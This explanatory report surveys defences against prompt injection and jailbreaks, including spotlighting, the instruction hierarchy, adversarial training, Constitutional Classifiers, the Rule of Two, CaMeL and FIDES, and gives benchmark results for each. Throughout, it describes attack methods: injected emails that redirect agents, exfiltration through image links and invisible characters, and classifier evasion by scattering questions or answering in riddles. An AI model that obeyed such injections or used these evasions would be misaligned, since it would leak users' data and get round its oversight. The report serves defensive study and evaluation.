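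Anthropic also stood to gain from the story, which showed how capable its model was and supported its argument that defenders need AI too. But it had to admit that its safeguards had failed and that its product had helped spy on real organisations. That admission makes the basic account credible, though the model's degree of autonomy remains uncertain.

Bitsight's forum study includes later, less well-documented examples. One forum member described using a browser agent to break into a company's account on Notion, a service for shared documents. Another was selling MONST3R-AI, an automated hacking tool that runs on stolen access keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models, so the keys' owners pay for the attacks. Bitsight could not verify the seller's claim of 1,072 findings on 199 machines.

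Help Net Security also reports that skilled criminals are moving to models with downloadable weights, and that some of them remove the safety training altogether. Those who do so don't need a jailbreak. Anthropic could detect the spying campaign because the hackers used its service, but no model developer can monitor or ban someone who runs a downloaded model on a rented server.

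## How well do training and filters hold up?

Developers try to keep attackers from deceiving a model by marking text that comes from outside sources, training the model to resist attacks and adding filters. These measures have made the best assistants much harder to attack, but no one has shown that any of them stops skilled attackers who can study it and keep trying. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve published defences. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although researchers had originally reported success rates near zero for the majority. The best argument for such measures is that they make attacks take more time and effort. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, experts needed ten minutes to find a general jailbreak for one leading system and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

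### Marking untrusted text

The easiest defence to add changes only the prompt. In spotlighting, the application marks text from outside sources and tells the model how to treat it. Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, inserted special tokens throughout the retrieved text and told the model not to trust any instructions between them. (Nasr and colleagues describe a version that marks the trusted text instead.) If Maya's assistant used spotlighting, the model would still receive the salesman's paragraph about a "comparison desk", but the paragraph would be marked throughout and the model would be told not to obey marked text.

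Spotlighting uses only a few extra tokens and needs no training. But it works only if the model follows one more instruction in its prompt, and it doesn't make the salesman's paragraph any less persuasive.

A similar method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the outside text to keep the model focused on it. Both methods assume that an injection works by distracting the model from the user's task. Nasr and colleagues got around them by presenting the attacker's action as a step the task required. Repeating Maya's request for a summary doesn't help if the model treats forwarding the quotes as part of producing the summary.

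Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested four prompt-based defences on Gemini 2.0 by trying to make it leak a user's passport number through a calendar tool. Three of them, including spotlighting, helped only a little, even against attacks not adapted to them. The fourth, a warning not to reveal private information, worked much better. This seems to be mainly because it came after the outside text, since similar advice placed before that text had little effect. An automated attacker called TAP, which writes injections in ordinary language and revises them, succeeded in 100% of test conversations without the warning and 10.8% with it, even after adapting to the warning.

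The warning can also block legitimate requests. An assistant that must never reveal private information can't give a hotel the user's passport number, even when the user wants it to. Shi and colleagues also suspect that the warning might do worse against longer attacks than it did in their simple test, where the attacker needed just one extra tool call.

### Training the model to rank its sources

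Developers can also train the model to treat sources differently, so that its behaviour doesn't depend on a reminder in the prompt. The instruction hierarchy, which OpenAI researchers proposed in 2024, ranks instructions by their source. Through training examples that include instructions of different rank, the model learns to follow lower-ranked instructions only when they are compatible with higher-ranked ones. Shi and colleagues note that the original work reported little loss of performance in ordinary use.

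Because of this training, current models seldom let a user openly override the application builder. An injection in an email is harder to rank correctly because the model first has to recognise that the text came from outside, and experiments by Ye and colleagues showed that it often misjudges this because of the text's style. The ranking also doesn't apply when the outside text makes a false claim without giving an order.

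An overly strict ranking would make the assistant less useful. If Maya says "do what my manager asks in this email", she wants the assistant to follow the instructions in the email. If the same email quotes a message from the salesman, she presumably doesn't want the assistant to follow any instructions in that message, so no fixed rule about emails handles both cases.

StruQ (short for "structured queries") makes the separation stricter. The application puts instructions and data in two sections marked by reserved tokens, and removes those tokens from the data so that an attacker cannot forge them. Researchers then fine-tune the model on examples that have an injection in the data section and a correct answer that ignores it. This is close to the parameterised prompt that Willison wanted in 2022, except that the model still reads both sections together and has only learned to treat them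 differently. SecAlign, a later method, trains the model on a pair of answers for each example, to prefer the one that does the user's task over the one that obeys the injection.

These methods work only with a model trained for them, and the training can reduce the model's abilities, as in the fine-tuning experiment by Zverev and colleagues. But the results on known attacks look excellent. Meta SecAlign, an open model trained this way, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a test environment for agents that do office tasks.

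The filter can delete a reserved token from the salesman's email, but not ordinary sentences that resemble a system prompt. Nasr and colleagues found that most of their successful attacks on models trained against injections imitated system-level instructions in this way.

### Training against an attacker that keeps improving

A model trained on a fixed collection of injections may learn to recognise only those. Google and OpenAI therefore use automated attackers to search for injections that still work against the current model.

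To train Gemini 2.5, Shi and colleagues generated a wide range of conversations in which an assistant used tools and had access to invented private data. Automated attackers then searched for texts that made the model leak the data. For each successful attack, the researchers used the warning described above to get a safe response from the model. A separate check kept only responses that did what the user asked and ignored the injection, and the researchers trained the model on these.

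They then ran new attacks, adapted to Gemini 2.5, and compared the results with those for Gemini 2.0. TAP and Actor Critic generate prompts in ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for effective strings of random tokens. The table shows the share of test conversations in which each attack extracted the passport number.

| Attacker | Email tool, Gemini 2.0 | Email tool, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar tool, Gemini 2.5 |
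|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of about 47% (in percentage points) across the six pairs. Training stopped nearly all attacks that used random strings but helped much less against ordinary language, which a real attacker would be more likely to use. TAP still succeeded almost every time with the calendar tool, possibly because the training data included the email tool but not the calendar. Shi and colleagues also suspect that Gemini 2.5, as a more capable model, was better at following instructions in general, including the attacker's.

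Adding the warning to Gemini 2.5 reduced TAP's success rate with the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. The warning alone had reduced the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so a few sentences in the prompt provided most of the protection in this case and the training added little.

The training did not noticeably harm the model's general abilities, although earlier research had often found that such training made models worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched other top models on a public leaderboard where people vote for the better of two answers.

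Before the adaptive tests, Shi and colleagues ran 1,799 prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that if they had stopped there, they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that targets the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. The attacker is trained by reinforcement learning, receiving a reward when an attack works. It proposes an injection, and a simulator runs the agent on it and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats this several times before settling on a final version. This gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders, who cannot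 see the agent's full reasoning.

The attacks it found could steer the agent through tens or hundreds of steps, and some used strategies that OpenAI's human testers had not discovered. In one, the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against such attacks, released it to all Atlas users, and plans to keep repeating the process.

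OpenAI did not publish success rates from before and after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. The approach also protects only against kinds of attack that OpenAI's attacker finds or that OpenAI notices people using. The company writes that prompt injection, like scams aimed at people, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

### Filters against injections

A filter can check outside text before the model reads it. The simplest kind measures perplexity, or how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Random strings have high perplexity. Shi and colleagues set such a filter so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, which is already a lot for a busy mailbox, and their best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. The attack was written in ordinary language, so its perplexity was too low to set off the filter.

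Another of their filters is a separate model that receives only the user's request and the assistant's response. It checks whether the response makes sense for that request. The salesman's claim that a comparison desk exists could not mislead this filter, because the filter would never receive his paragraph. It would receive only Maya's request for a summary and the assistant's attempt to email her suppliers' quotes to someone. But it could not catch a summary that wrongly described his bid as the cheapest, and it might block a reasonable action whose purpose is clear only from the email. Overall, the filters that Shi and colleagues tested had middling results.

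Anthropic reported a larger effect in November 2025, when it tested its Chrome extension against an automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each test environment. Anthropic's filters scan outside content for hidden text, manipulated images and deceptive buttons, and change how Claude proceeds when they detect an attack. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Model alone | With the original safeguards | With improved safeguards |
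|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.8% | 10.7% | 2.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13.8% | 10.8% | 1.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.0% | 11.1% | 2.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 7.6% | 1.4% |

The original safeguards did little, while the improved ones stopped at least four-fifths of the attacks that had worked on the model alone. Sonnet 4.5 was no harder to attack than Sonnet 4, so users of those models gained more from better filters than from the newer model. Anthropic acknowledged that even a 1% success rate was a meaningful risk.

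These figures are now out of date, and later browser tests of Claude with safeguards had results at or near zero. But progress has not been steady. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking injections, and criticised Anthropic for reporting this quietly under a reassuring headline. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that read the same system card for engineering teams, highlighted an improvement in coding. Buyers therefore need to look at results for the kind of work they plan to give the assistant.

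### Constitutional Classifiers

Filters have their strongest record against jailbreaks in a narrow field. Anthropic developed its Constitutional Classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The "constitution" is a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. High-school chemistry is permitted, for example, but help purifying restricted chemicals is not. A language model generates questions and answers of each kind, and software varies them by translating, rephrasing and adding known jailbreak techniques. Anthropic trains two classifiers on the result. One checks the user's input, and the other reassesses the model's answer after each token, so it can stop a dangerous answer partway through.

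The aim is to prevent universal jailbreaks, methods that work on most questions in a field. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) argues that these are the main danger because a non-expert trying to make a weapon would need reliable answers to many questions and couldn't tell if an answer was wrong.

Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which had to get answers to ten forbidden questions. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got all ten answers at even half the detail of an unprotected model, or more than six at a similar level of detail. One report looked like a success, but a software error had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged the answer.

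The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests for everyday use. Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version and tested it with automated attacks. It blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts of kinds left out of its training, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. The classifiers raised the share of ordinary traffic refused by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. News reports and summaries often combine the two sets of results, but the prototype was the version that withstood 3,000 hours of human testing, and the modest increases in refusals and computing were measured on the later version.

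By January 2026, Anthropic had found two ways around this design. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) explains that an attacker could scatter the parts of a forbidden question through harmless-looking material, such as a computer program, and have the model put them together. The attacker could also get the model to answer in riddles or code names, so that a classifier reading only the answer couldn't identify the subject. These tricks made the model less competent, and two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between those scores worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find versions that reduced the model's competence even less.

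The new design checks the question and answer together, which makes a riddle much easier to recognise. At first this took a lot of computation, because a fairly large classifier had to process everything. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation by adding a lighter first check that sends only suspicious conversations to the larger classifier. In the final version, the first check is a probe on activations the model has already computed, so it adds almost no computation. It sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier.

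Human testers tried to get each version to answer eight forbidden questions. In the table, a "serious flaw" is an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| Design | Computing cost compared with the earlier design | Serious flaws found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier design: separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
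| One classifier for question and answer together | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one if needed | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final design: probe first, larger classifier if needed | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The new system uses much less computing, but Anthropic's fortyfold figure compares it with the most compute-intensive design in the table, not the one it replaced. Most of the fall in refusals from 0.38% to 0.05% did not come from the new ideas, since Anthropic's own rebuilt version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%. A rate of 0.05% is one request in 2,000. That includes requests the system was right to refuse, so wrongful refusals are rarer still, but they probably fall mainly on chemists and biologists. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the larger classifiers did.

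The gain in security is encouraging but less certain, because the evidence for it is based on very few discovered flaws. Testers spent about 1,700 hours on the final design and found one serious flaw and no universal jailbreak. At the earlier design's rate of discovery, 198,000 attempts would have produced an average of 3.7 serious flaws, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

People outside the bounty programme have also had more success than those in it. According to a footnote in the paper, experts found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, using automated tools and considerable effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) announced an automated method that develops universal jailbreaks with no feedback except whether the system blocks each input. UK AISI believes it is the first automated attack to succeed against Constitutional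 Classifiers. Human attackers had previously spent over 3,700 hours on the classifiers, with one complete success.

Filters are harder to apply to computer security than to weapons, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. Claude Fable 5 has classifiers for both fields. *Behold Mythos!* explains that when they flag a prompt, the system either refuses or passes it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user. Three days after Fable 5's release in June 2026, the US government restricted it. AI Safety Newsletter's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* attributes this to a cybersecurity jailbreak, which Anthropic addressed before the model returned on July 1. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced wrongful blocks but deliberately kept a wide safety margin, so its filters still stop some legitimate security work.

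### The time and money a jailbreak takes

Since every system can eventually be jailbroken, the UK AI Security Institute also measures how long its experts take to do it. The most cited comparison, published in December 2025, covers two leading systems released six months apart. On the first, experts took ten minutes to get answers to a range of questions about biological misuse, using a method that was already public. On the second, they had to invent a new method, which took over seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute attributes the increase to extra safety training, real-time monitoring such as Anthropic's classifiers, and faster fixes for known jailbreaks.

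Two systems are not enough to establish a trend, and the time needed to break one depends on who is attacking and what they already know. Seven hours is not long for a determined person, although a novice would probably need far more. The improvement is limited to areas where developers have invested. Davies reports that it took five hours to break safeguards against biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, and that models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Anyone who downloads a model can switch off the filters around it.

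Computer security is now receiving similar attention, with mixed results. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, the institute took six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company has also extended its monitoring of high-risk users across conversations, which should make it harder to split a forbidden task into innocent-looking parts.

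Another way to compare safeguards is by how much it costs to get past them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes a toolkit that splits known jailbreaks into parts and automatically recombines them. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts on four models and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a method that worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough for every field tested, and $24 for cyber attacks alone. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the cost was less than $300. The toolkit found no such method for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimates that finding one this way would cost over $14,000.

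GPT-5.6 looks weaker in other tests. Penligent, a security company, points to OpenAI's own system card, which reports that the UK institute found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing before launch, some within hours. The two results are compatible because OpenAI repaired those specific attacks before release, and because the institute's experts could invent new methods while FAR.AI's toolkit recombined old ones. FAR.AI calls its leaderboard a floor and notes that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks tenfold for some models. A low price on the leaderboard is therefore strong evidence that a model is badly protected, but a high price is weaker evidence that it is safe.

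This fits the results of automated tests on current Claude models. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) used four families of automated attack on 7,826 harmful requests, and three judge models voted on each apparent success. Disguising a request in a fixed way, as with the Base64 trick of 2023, almost never worked. Most successful attacks adapted to the model's replies.

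### Twelve defences and four kinds of attack

*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, tests twelve defences, which use a range of methods, against attackers who know the defence and design the attack around it. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked each defence with whichever of four approaches seemed most likely to work: gradient-based attacks, reinforcement learning, search-based attacks and human red-teaming. In the first three, a program proposes an attack, scores the result and uses the score to improve the next proposal. For the fourth, the team held an online competition with more than 500 participants.

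| Defence | How it works | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by source | Over 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Over 95% |
| RPO (against jailbreaks) | Adds a computer-optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers (against jailbreaks) | Trains the model to break off harmful answers | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains on separate instructions and data | Succeeded in every case tested |
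| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Classify text as safe or suspect | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or suspect | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model from repeating a secret key | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

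Several of these defenses had looked almost perfect against fixed attacks, with success rates for the attacker as low as 1% for spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% for Meta SecAlign.

The defences failed for related reasons. Those that relied on training or a carefully chosen prompt had been developed against a limited set of attacks, and the new attacks were different. The classifiers missed injections that read like ordinary office notes, and could have caught them only by also flagging many harmless notes. Data Sentinel relies on an injection pulling the model away from its assigned task, but an attacker can keep the task and redefine its terms. MELON relies on an injected command having the same effect both times the agent runs, but an attacker who knows this can write text that has a different effect on the second run.

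In a selected set of scenarios, the search program's attacks succeeded in 69%, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the people, since hundreds of them worked on the same scenarios and one success by anyone was enough. It still fairly reflects the danger to a popular product, which also has many people trying to break it.

The percentages can't be compared with each other, because the researchers tested each defence on roughly the tasks its inventors had used. They show how often an attacker succeeds after a long search with plenty of computing power, and in some cases with access to the filter's confidence score, whereas the rates of 0.2% or 3.1% in recent benchmarks describe a single attempt. A salesman who emails Maya doesn't see that score and may never learn why an attempt failed.

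Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored the cost of the attacks. In their view, a defence that someone can defeat with a day of rented computing is not secure. That is the right standard for a claim of robustness, and these defences did not meet it.

### What a higher cost is worth

Developers reply that a defence can be worth having even if a determined attacker can break it. Shi and colleagues make this argument for Gemini, and OpenAI says its work on Atlas aims partly to make attacks harder. The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Seven people worked on both the Gemini paper and *The Attacker Moves Second*, which recommends keeping classifiers as a limited layer of protection because they stop careless attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* also notes that, in research on image recognition, training gave real robustness only when it kept generating new attacks throughout. OpenAI's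 repeated training against its best attacker is much closer to that method than StruQ or SecAlign is.

The low rates of 2026 models suggest that this kind of investment helps, and in September Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 was its most resistant model yet on an outside injection benchmark. Nasr and colleagues studied older models and gave their attackers much more freedom, so these results don't contradict theirs. Nobody has published a test of the newest models in which hundreds of skilled people attack the complete product with full knowledge of its defences.

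Raising the cost of an attack deters attackers less when they can reuse it more often. Developing an injection against the undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 in Shi and colleagues' tests. Suppose better defences raised this to $5,000 and each victim was worth $2 to the attacker. The attacker would then need 2,500 victims to break even, and would lose money if the developer detected and blocked the attack after 500. The same defence would help a slower developer much less, because the attacker could spread the cost over far more victims.

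The UK institute similarly argues that delaying jailbreaks is useful. If strong safeguards make a dangerous ability hard to access for a year or two, governments and companies can use that time to prepare before cheaper or less protected models gain the same ability.

Expense and effort deter attackers much less when they want something from one particular victim. A spy looking for the terms of a planned takeover might be willing to spend $5,000, or several weeks, on an injection that has to work only once. The developer would also have only one case to notice.

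## Can a system be designed so that a deceived assistant does little harm?

Builders can stop a deceived assistant from stealing data or taking actions nobody asked for, but only by limiting what it can do. They can withhold one of the abilities an attack needs, or have ordinary software check every action before it happens. The strictest of these designs stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a widely used test, but the assistants completed fewer tasks. These designs do not stop a stranger's email from making a summary false, and hardly anyone has tested them against attackers who know how they work.

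All these designs assume that training and filters will sometimes fail. Microsoft advises designers to expect that an injection or a model error can make an agent do anything a user could ask of it.

### The Rule of Two

Stealing data through an injection takes all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta: private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule that allows an agent at most two of three properties within one session: it processes untrustworthy input, it has access to private data or sensitive systems, and it can change things or communicate externally. If an agent needs all three, the rule requires a person to approve its actions or the builder to find another reliable check. Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it includes any change the agent makes, so the rule also covers an injection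 that deletes a calendar event and sends nothing out.

Maya's assistant has all three properties, so its builder would have to restrict one. The practical choice is to let it send mail only to approved addresses, or only after Maya has checked the draft. The salesman's paragraph might still deceive the model, but he would not get the quotes. The other two restrictions are less practical. If the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, the salesman might well be on the list, because he is one of Maya's suppliers. If it worked without private data, it would be no use for her mailbox.

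The right pair depends on the job. Meta gives the example of a research assistant that can open any website and fill in forms, but only in a browser that isn't logged in to any of the user's accounts. A coding agent with access to a company's live systems would instead read only material from authors the company trusts.

An agent may also switch from one pair of capabilities to another during a session. It could search the web first, then turn off outside communication before it opens internal files. The switch has to be permanent because the text from the web stays in the context window. Saved memory complicates this. Meta treats a fresh context window as a new start, but an assistant that loads last week's notes may also load text a stranger wrote.

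Evoke Security (2025), a security company, calls the rule a good starting point but "not enough". It objects that removing abilities makes agents less useful, and that asking for approval shifts the burden to users, who often approve things they shouldn't. Meta concedes that users may confirm a warning blindly, and that the rule fits poorly with agents that work in the background, where nobody is available to ask.

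The rule's diagram overstates the protection it gives. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), the diagram labels any two properties "Safe" and all three "Danger", but in its text Meta promises only that the rule avoids the most serious consequences. An agent that reads strangers' mail and private files but can't act could still be tricked into telling Maya that the linen company's bid is the cheapest.

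### Closing the ways out

An assistant without a send command can still leak data, because the application may send it out when displaying the answer. *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) lists three routes to close: web requests, images and links. All three deliver private data to a web address the attacker controls, so the general remedy is to stop the model from choosing the address freely.

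For web requests, the builder can restrict the agent to services that will not pass data to anyone else. Meta suggests a looser limit that lets the agent open addresses returned by a trusted source, but not addresses it built itself. The source has to be trustworthy because an agent can spell out a secret by choosing among links that the attacker supplied, as Paul's attack on Claude showed.

Images are more urgent than links because a browser loads them without a click. The safest application shows no outside images in the model's answers. An application that needs them can check each image's address against a list of permitted ones. SearchLeak showed that this list has to name particular services instead of whole domains, and that the check has to finish before the browser displays any part of the answer. The same restrictions should cover files the assistant creates, since one of the ReLeak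 attacks put its link in a document.

Links need a similar list, and the application can show any other address as plain text. Even then, an injection can trick the user into leaking the data. It can tell the assistant to encode private data as a meaningless block of letters and ask the user to paste it into a website, promising a funny picture. Willison generally distrusts using AI to catch injections, but he makes an exception for a warning about this trick because a false alarm would do the user little harm.

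A reply the user asked for can also carry stolen data. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, point out that an injection could make the assistant encode secrets in invisible characters. Maya could read the draft carefully and find nothing wrong. Software can remove these characters, but it can't recognise every way of hiding a message in ordinary words.

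### Two models, one without tools

Blocking the ways data can leave protects Maya's quotes but not her calendar. Willison's proposed dual-model pattern aims to protect both by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses actions. A "privileged" model takes the user's requests and can use tools, while a "quarantined" model reads outside text but has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

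If Maya asks for a summary of her latest email, the privileged model sends the controller a command to fetch it. The controller stores the email under a label such as VAR1 and returns only the label. The privileged model then issues a command to summarize VAR1, so the controller passes the email to the quarantined model and stores the output as VAR2. The privileged model's last command is to display VAR2. Maya sees the summary, but the privileged model, which can send mail, never receives the text of the email or the summary.

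The salesman's paragraph can still mislead the quarantined model, but that model can't forward anything and can only write a misleading summary. The controller may pass an answer directly to the privileged model if software can verify that the answer is harmless, for example because it is one of a fixed set of categories. The controller must never pass along free text, since it could contain another injection.

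Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes an assistant harder to build and less pleasant to use, and the protection fails if a single programming mistake lets untrusted text reach the privileged model. It also assumes the user's own messages are safe, so it fails if Maya pastes the salesman's paragraph into her request.

### CaMeL and the address in Bob's email

Two years later, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out a further gap. The privileged model decides what to do, but the quarantined model may supply details such as who receives a file, so an attacker who can't add an action may still be able to redirect one. The researchers' system, CaMeL, keeps the two models and also tracks where each detail came from. Willison (2025) describes how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*.

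Suppose Maya writes, "Send the report to the address in Bob's email."

1. The privileged model receives this request and nothing else. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python, which fetches Bob's email, extracts an address from it, fetches the report and sends the report to the address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program one step at a time. It fetches Bob's email and records that the text comes from an email.
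3. The quarantined model reads the email and looks for the address. Its answer must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter stores the answer and records that it was derived from Bob's email. It also fetches the report, along with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter checks these records against a security policy. If the policy allows mail only to trusted addresses and this one is on the list, the report goes out. If the address is unknown, the interpreter can ask Maya.

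Suppose Bob's email contains a hidden instruction to forward last month's invoices. The model that writes the program never reads the instruction, and the model that reads it has no tools and can return only an address. Since the program has no step that involves invoices, the instruction can't cause them to be forwarded, however persuasive it is.

A false address is harder to deal with. If the attacker has forged the email or slipped a different address into it, the quarantined model returns that address in the correct form and the program continues as planned. The interpreter can trace the address to the email but can't tell whether it belongs to Bob. It can stop and ask Maya to approve the address, but she then has to notice that it's wrong. If she approves it, or if the policy allows any address from Bob's emails, the attacker gets the report. Blocking every address found in an email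 would prevent this, but it would also block Bob's real address, which Maya had asked the assistant to get from the email.

The design can also protect Maya's privacy. Extracting an address is easier than writing a program, so the quarantined model could be small enough to run on her own computer. The company that supplies the larger model would then see her request but not her mail.

The policies have to be written and kept up to date. Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, expect this to become unmanageable in a company with hundreds of connected services, each with its own rules. They also warn about side channels, which leak information through a program's behaviour instead of its output. If a program requests a web page once for every unit of a secret number, the site's owner can learn the number by counting the requests, even though none of them contains it. Tallam and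 Miller offer little data of their own, but CaMeL's inventors acknowledge the problem and, according to Narisetty and colleagues, demonstrated two working side channels against their own system.

### Measuring usefulness and security together

An assistant that refuses every task is secure but useless, so a test of these designs also has to measure how much work the assistant does. The AgentDojo benchmark gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks, such as listing the appointments on a certain day, in four simulated settings: an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. In the security tests, the benchmark hides an attacker's instructions in data that the agent will read, such as the description of a calendar event. Programs check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it carried out the attacker's.

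Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues compared defences on AgentDojo in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), with GPT-4o as the agent's model. The figures for CaMeL are its inventors' published ones, because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce them. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the agent followed the injection.

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success rate |
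|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
| Spotlighting | 71.7% | 55.6% | 41.7% |
| Tool filter (removes tools the task doesn't need) | 73.1% | 56.3% | 6.8% |
| CaMeL | 53.6% | 54.5% | 0% |
| Sanitizer (a model cleans each tool result) | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0% |

CaMeL stopped every attack but completed far fewer tasks than the undefended agent when nobody was attacking. Under attack it completed slightly more, since an agent that follows an injection often neglects the user's request. The drop in completed tasks seems to be smaller with better models. Narisetty and colleagues cite a result for OpenAI's o3 in which CaMeL completed 77% of tasks and the undefended agent 84%. CaMeL also used nearly three times as many tokens, which makes it slower and more expensive to run.

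The last row of the table matters most for interpreting the zeros. The sanitizer, which is just a language model that removes suspicious instructions from whatever the tools return, matched CaMeL's security and was much more useful. Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that AgentDojo is too easy, because they found bugs, flawed measures of success and, above all, weak attacks. If the benchmark imitated a determined attacker well, the same result would suggest that CaMeL was unnecessary. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also reports an attack success rate of zero on AgentDojo, with a quite different defence that reruns the agent on altered data to find out what is driving its next action.

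The sanitizer's score of zero on AgentDojo means that these particular attacks failed to fool it. Better-worded attacks might succeed, as they did against the filters that Nasr and colleagues broke, but they can't add a step to a program that CaMeL's privileged model has already written. Willison argues that in security a filter that catches 99% of attacks is a failure, because attackers will look for the other 1%. CaMeL offers a stronger guarantee against a narrower set of harms, a difference that AgentDojo's scores don't capture.

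### FIDES and labels for trust and secrecy

CaMeL works best when a request contains enough information to plan the whole task. A request like "Do the jobs in today's to-do list" lacks that information, because the assistant has to read the list before it knows which tools to use. That may be why agents using CaMeL completed so few of the refund and office tasks described earlier, many of which depended on what a record contained.

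Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the main model read outside text but restricts what it can do afterwards. It attaches two labels to every piece of data, one for whether the source is trusted and one for who may read the data. When the agent combines data, the result is untrusted if any source is untrusted, and only people who may read every source may read it. For example, if Ann, Ben and Carla may read one file, and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

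Before each tool call, a program outside the model applies rules to the labels. One rule allows an action with real consequences only if no untrusted text influenced the decision to take it. Another allows data to leave only if every recipient has permission to read it. The builder decides which rules apply to which tool. The rule about recipients would stop the salesman from receiving quotes he has no right to read, though it does not prevent an injection from working.

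If the main model read the salesman's email directly, everything it did afterwards would count as untrusted and it could no longer send mail. FIDES therefore hides untrusted text behind a label, as in the dual-model pattern, and lets the main model query a quarantined model about it. The main model can restrict the form of the answer, for example by accepting only yes or no on whether an email contains a meeting request. That answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among eight options carries at most three (log₂ 8), which is far too little to contain an instruction. A builder may therefore let the agent act on the answer. An attacker can still cause a false "yes" and put an unwanted meeting in the calendar, but cannot turn the meeting request into an order to send files.

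Costa and colleagues ran attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo, and 152 succeeded when there was no defence. With FIDES, 21 succeeded when its rules were turned off and none succeeded when they were on. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack. The middle column is for a simpler agent that applies the same rules but cannot hide untrusted text.

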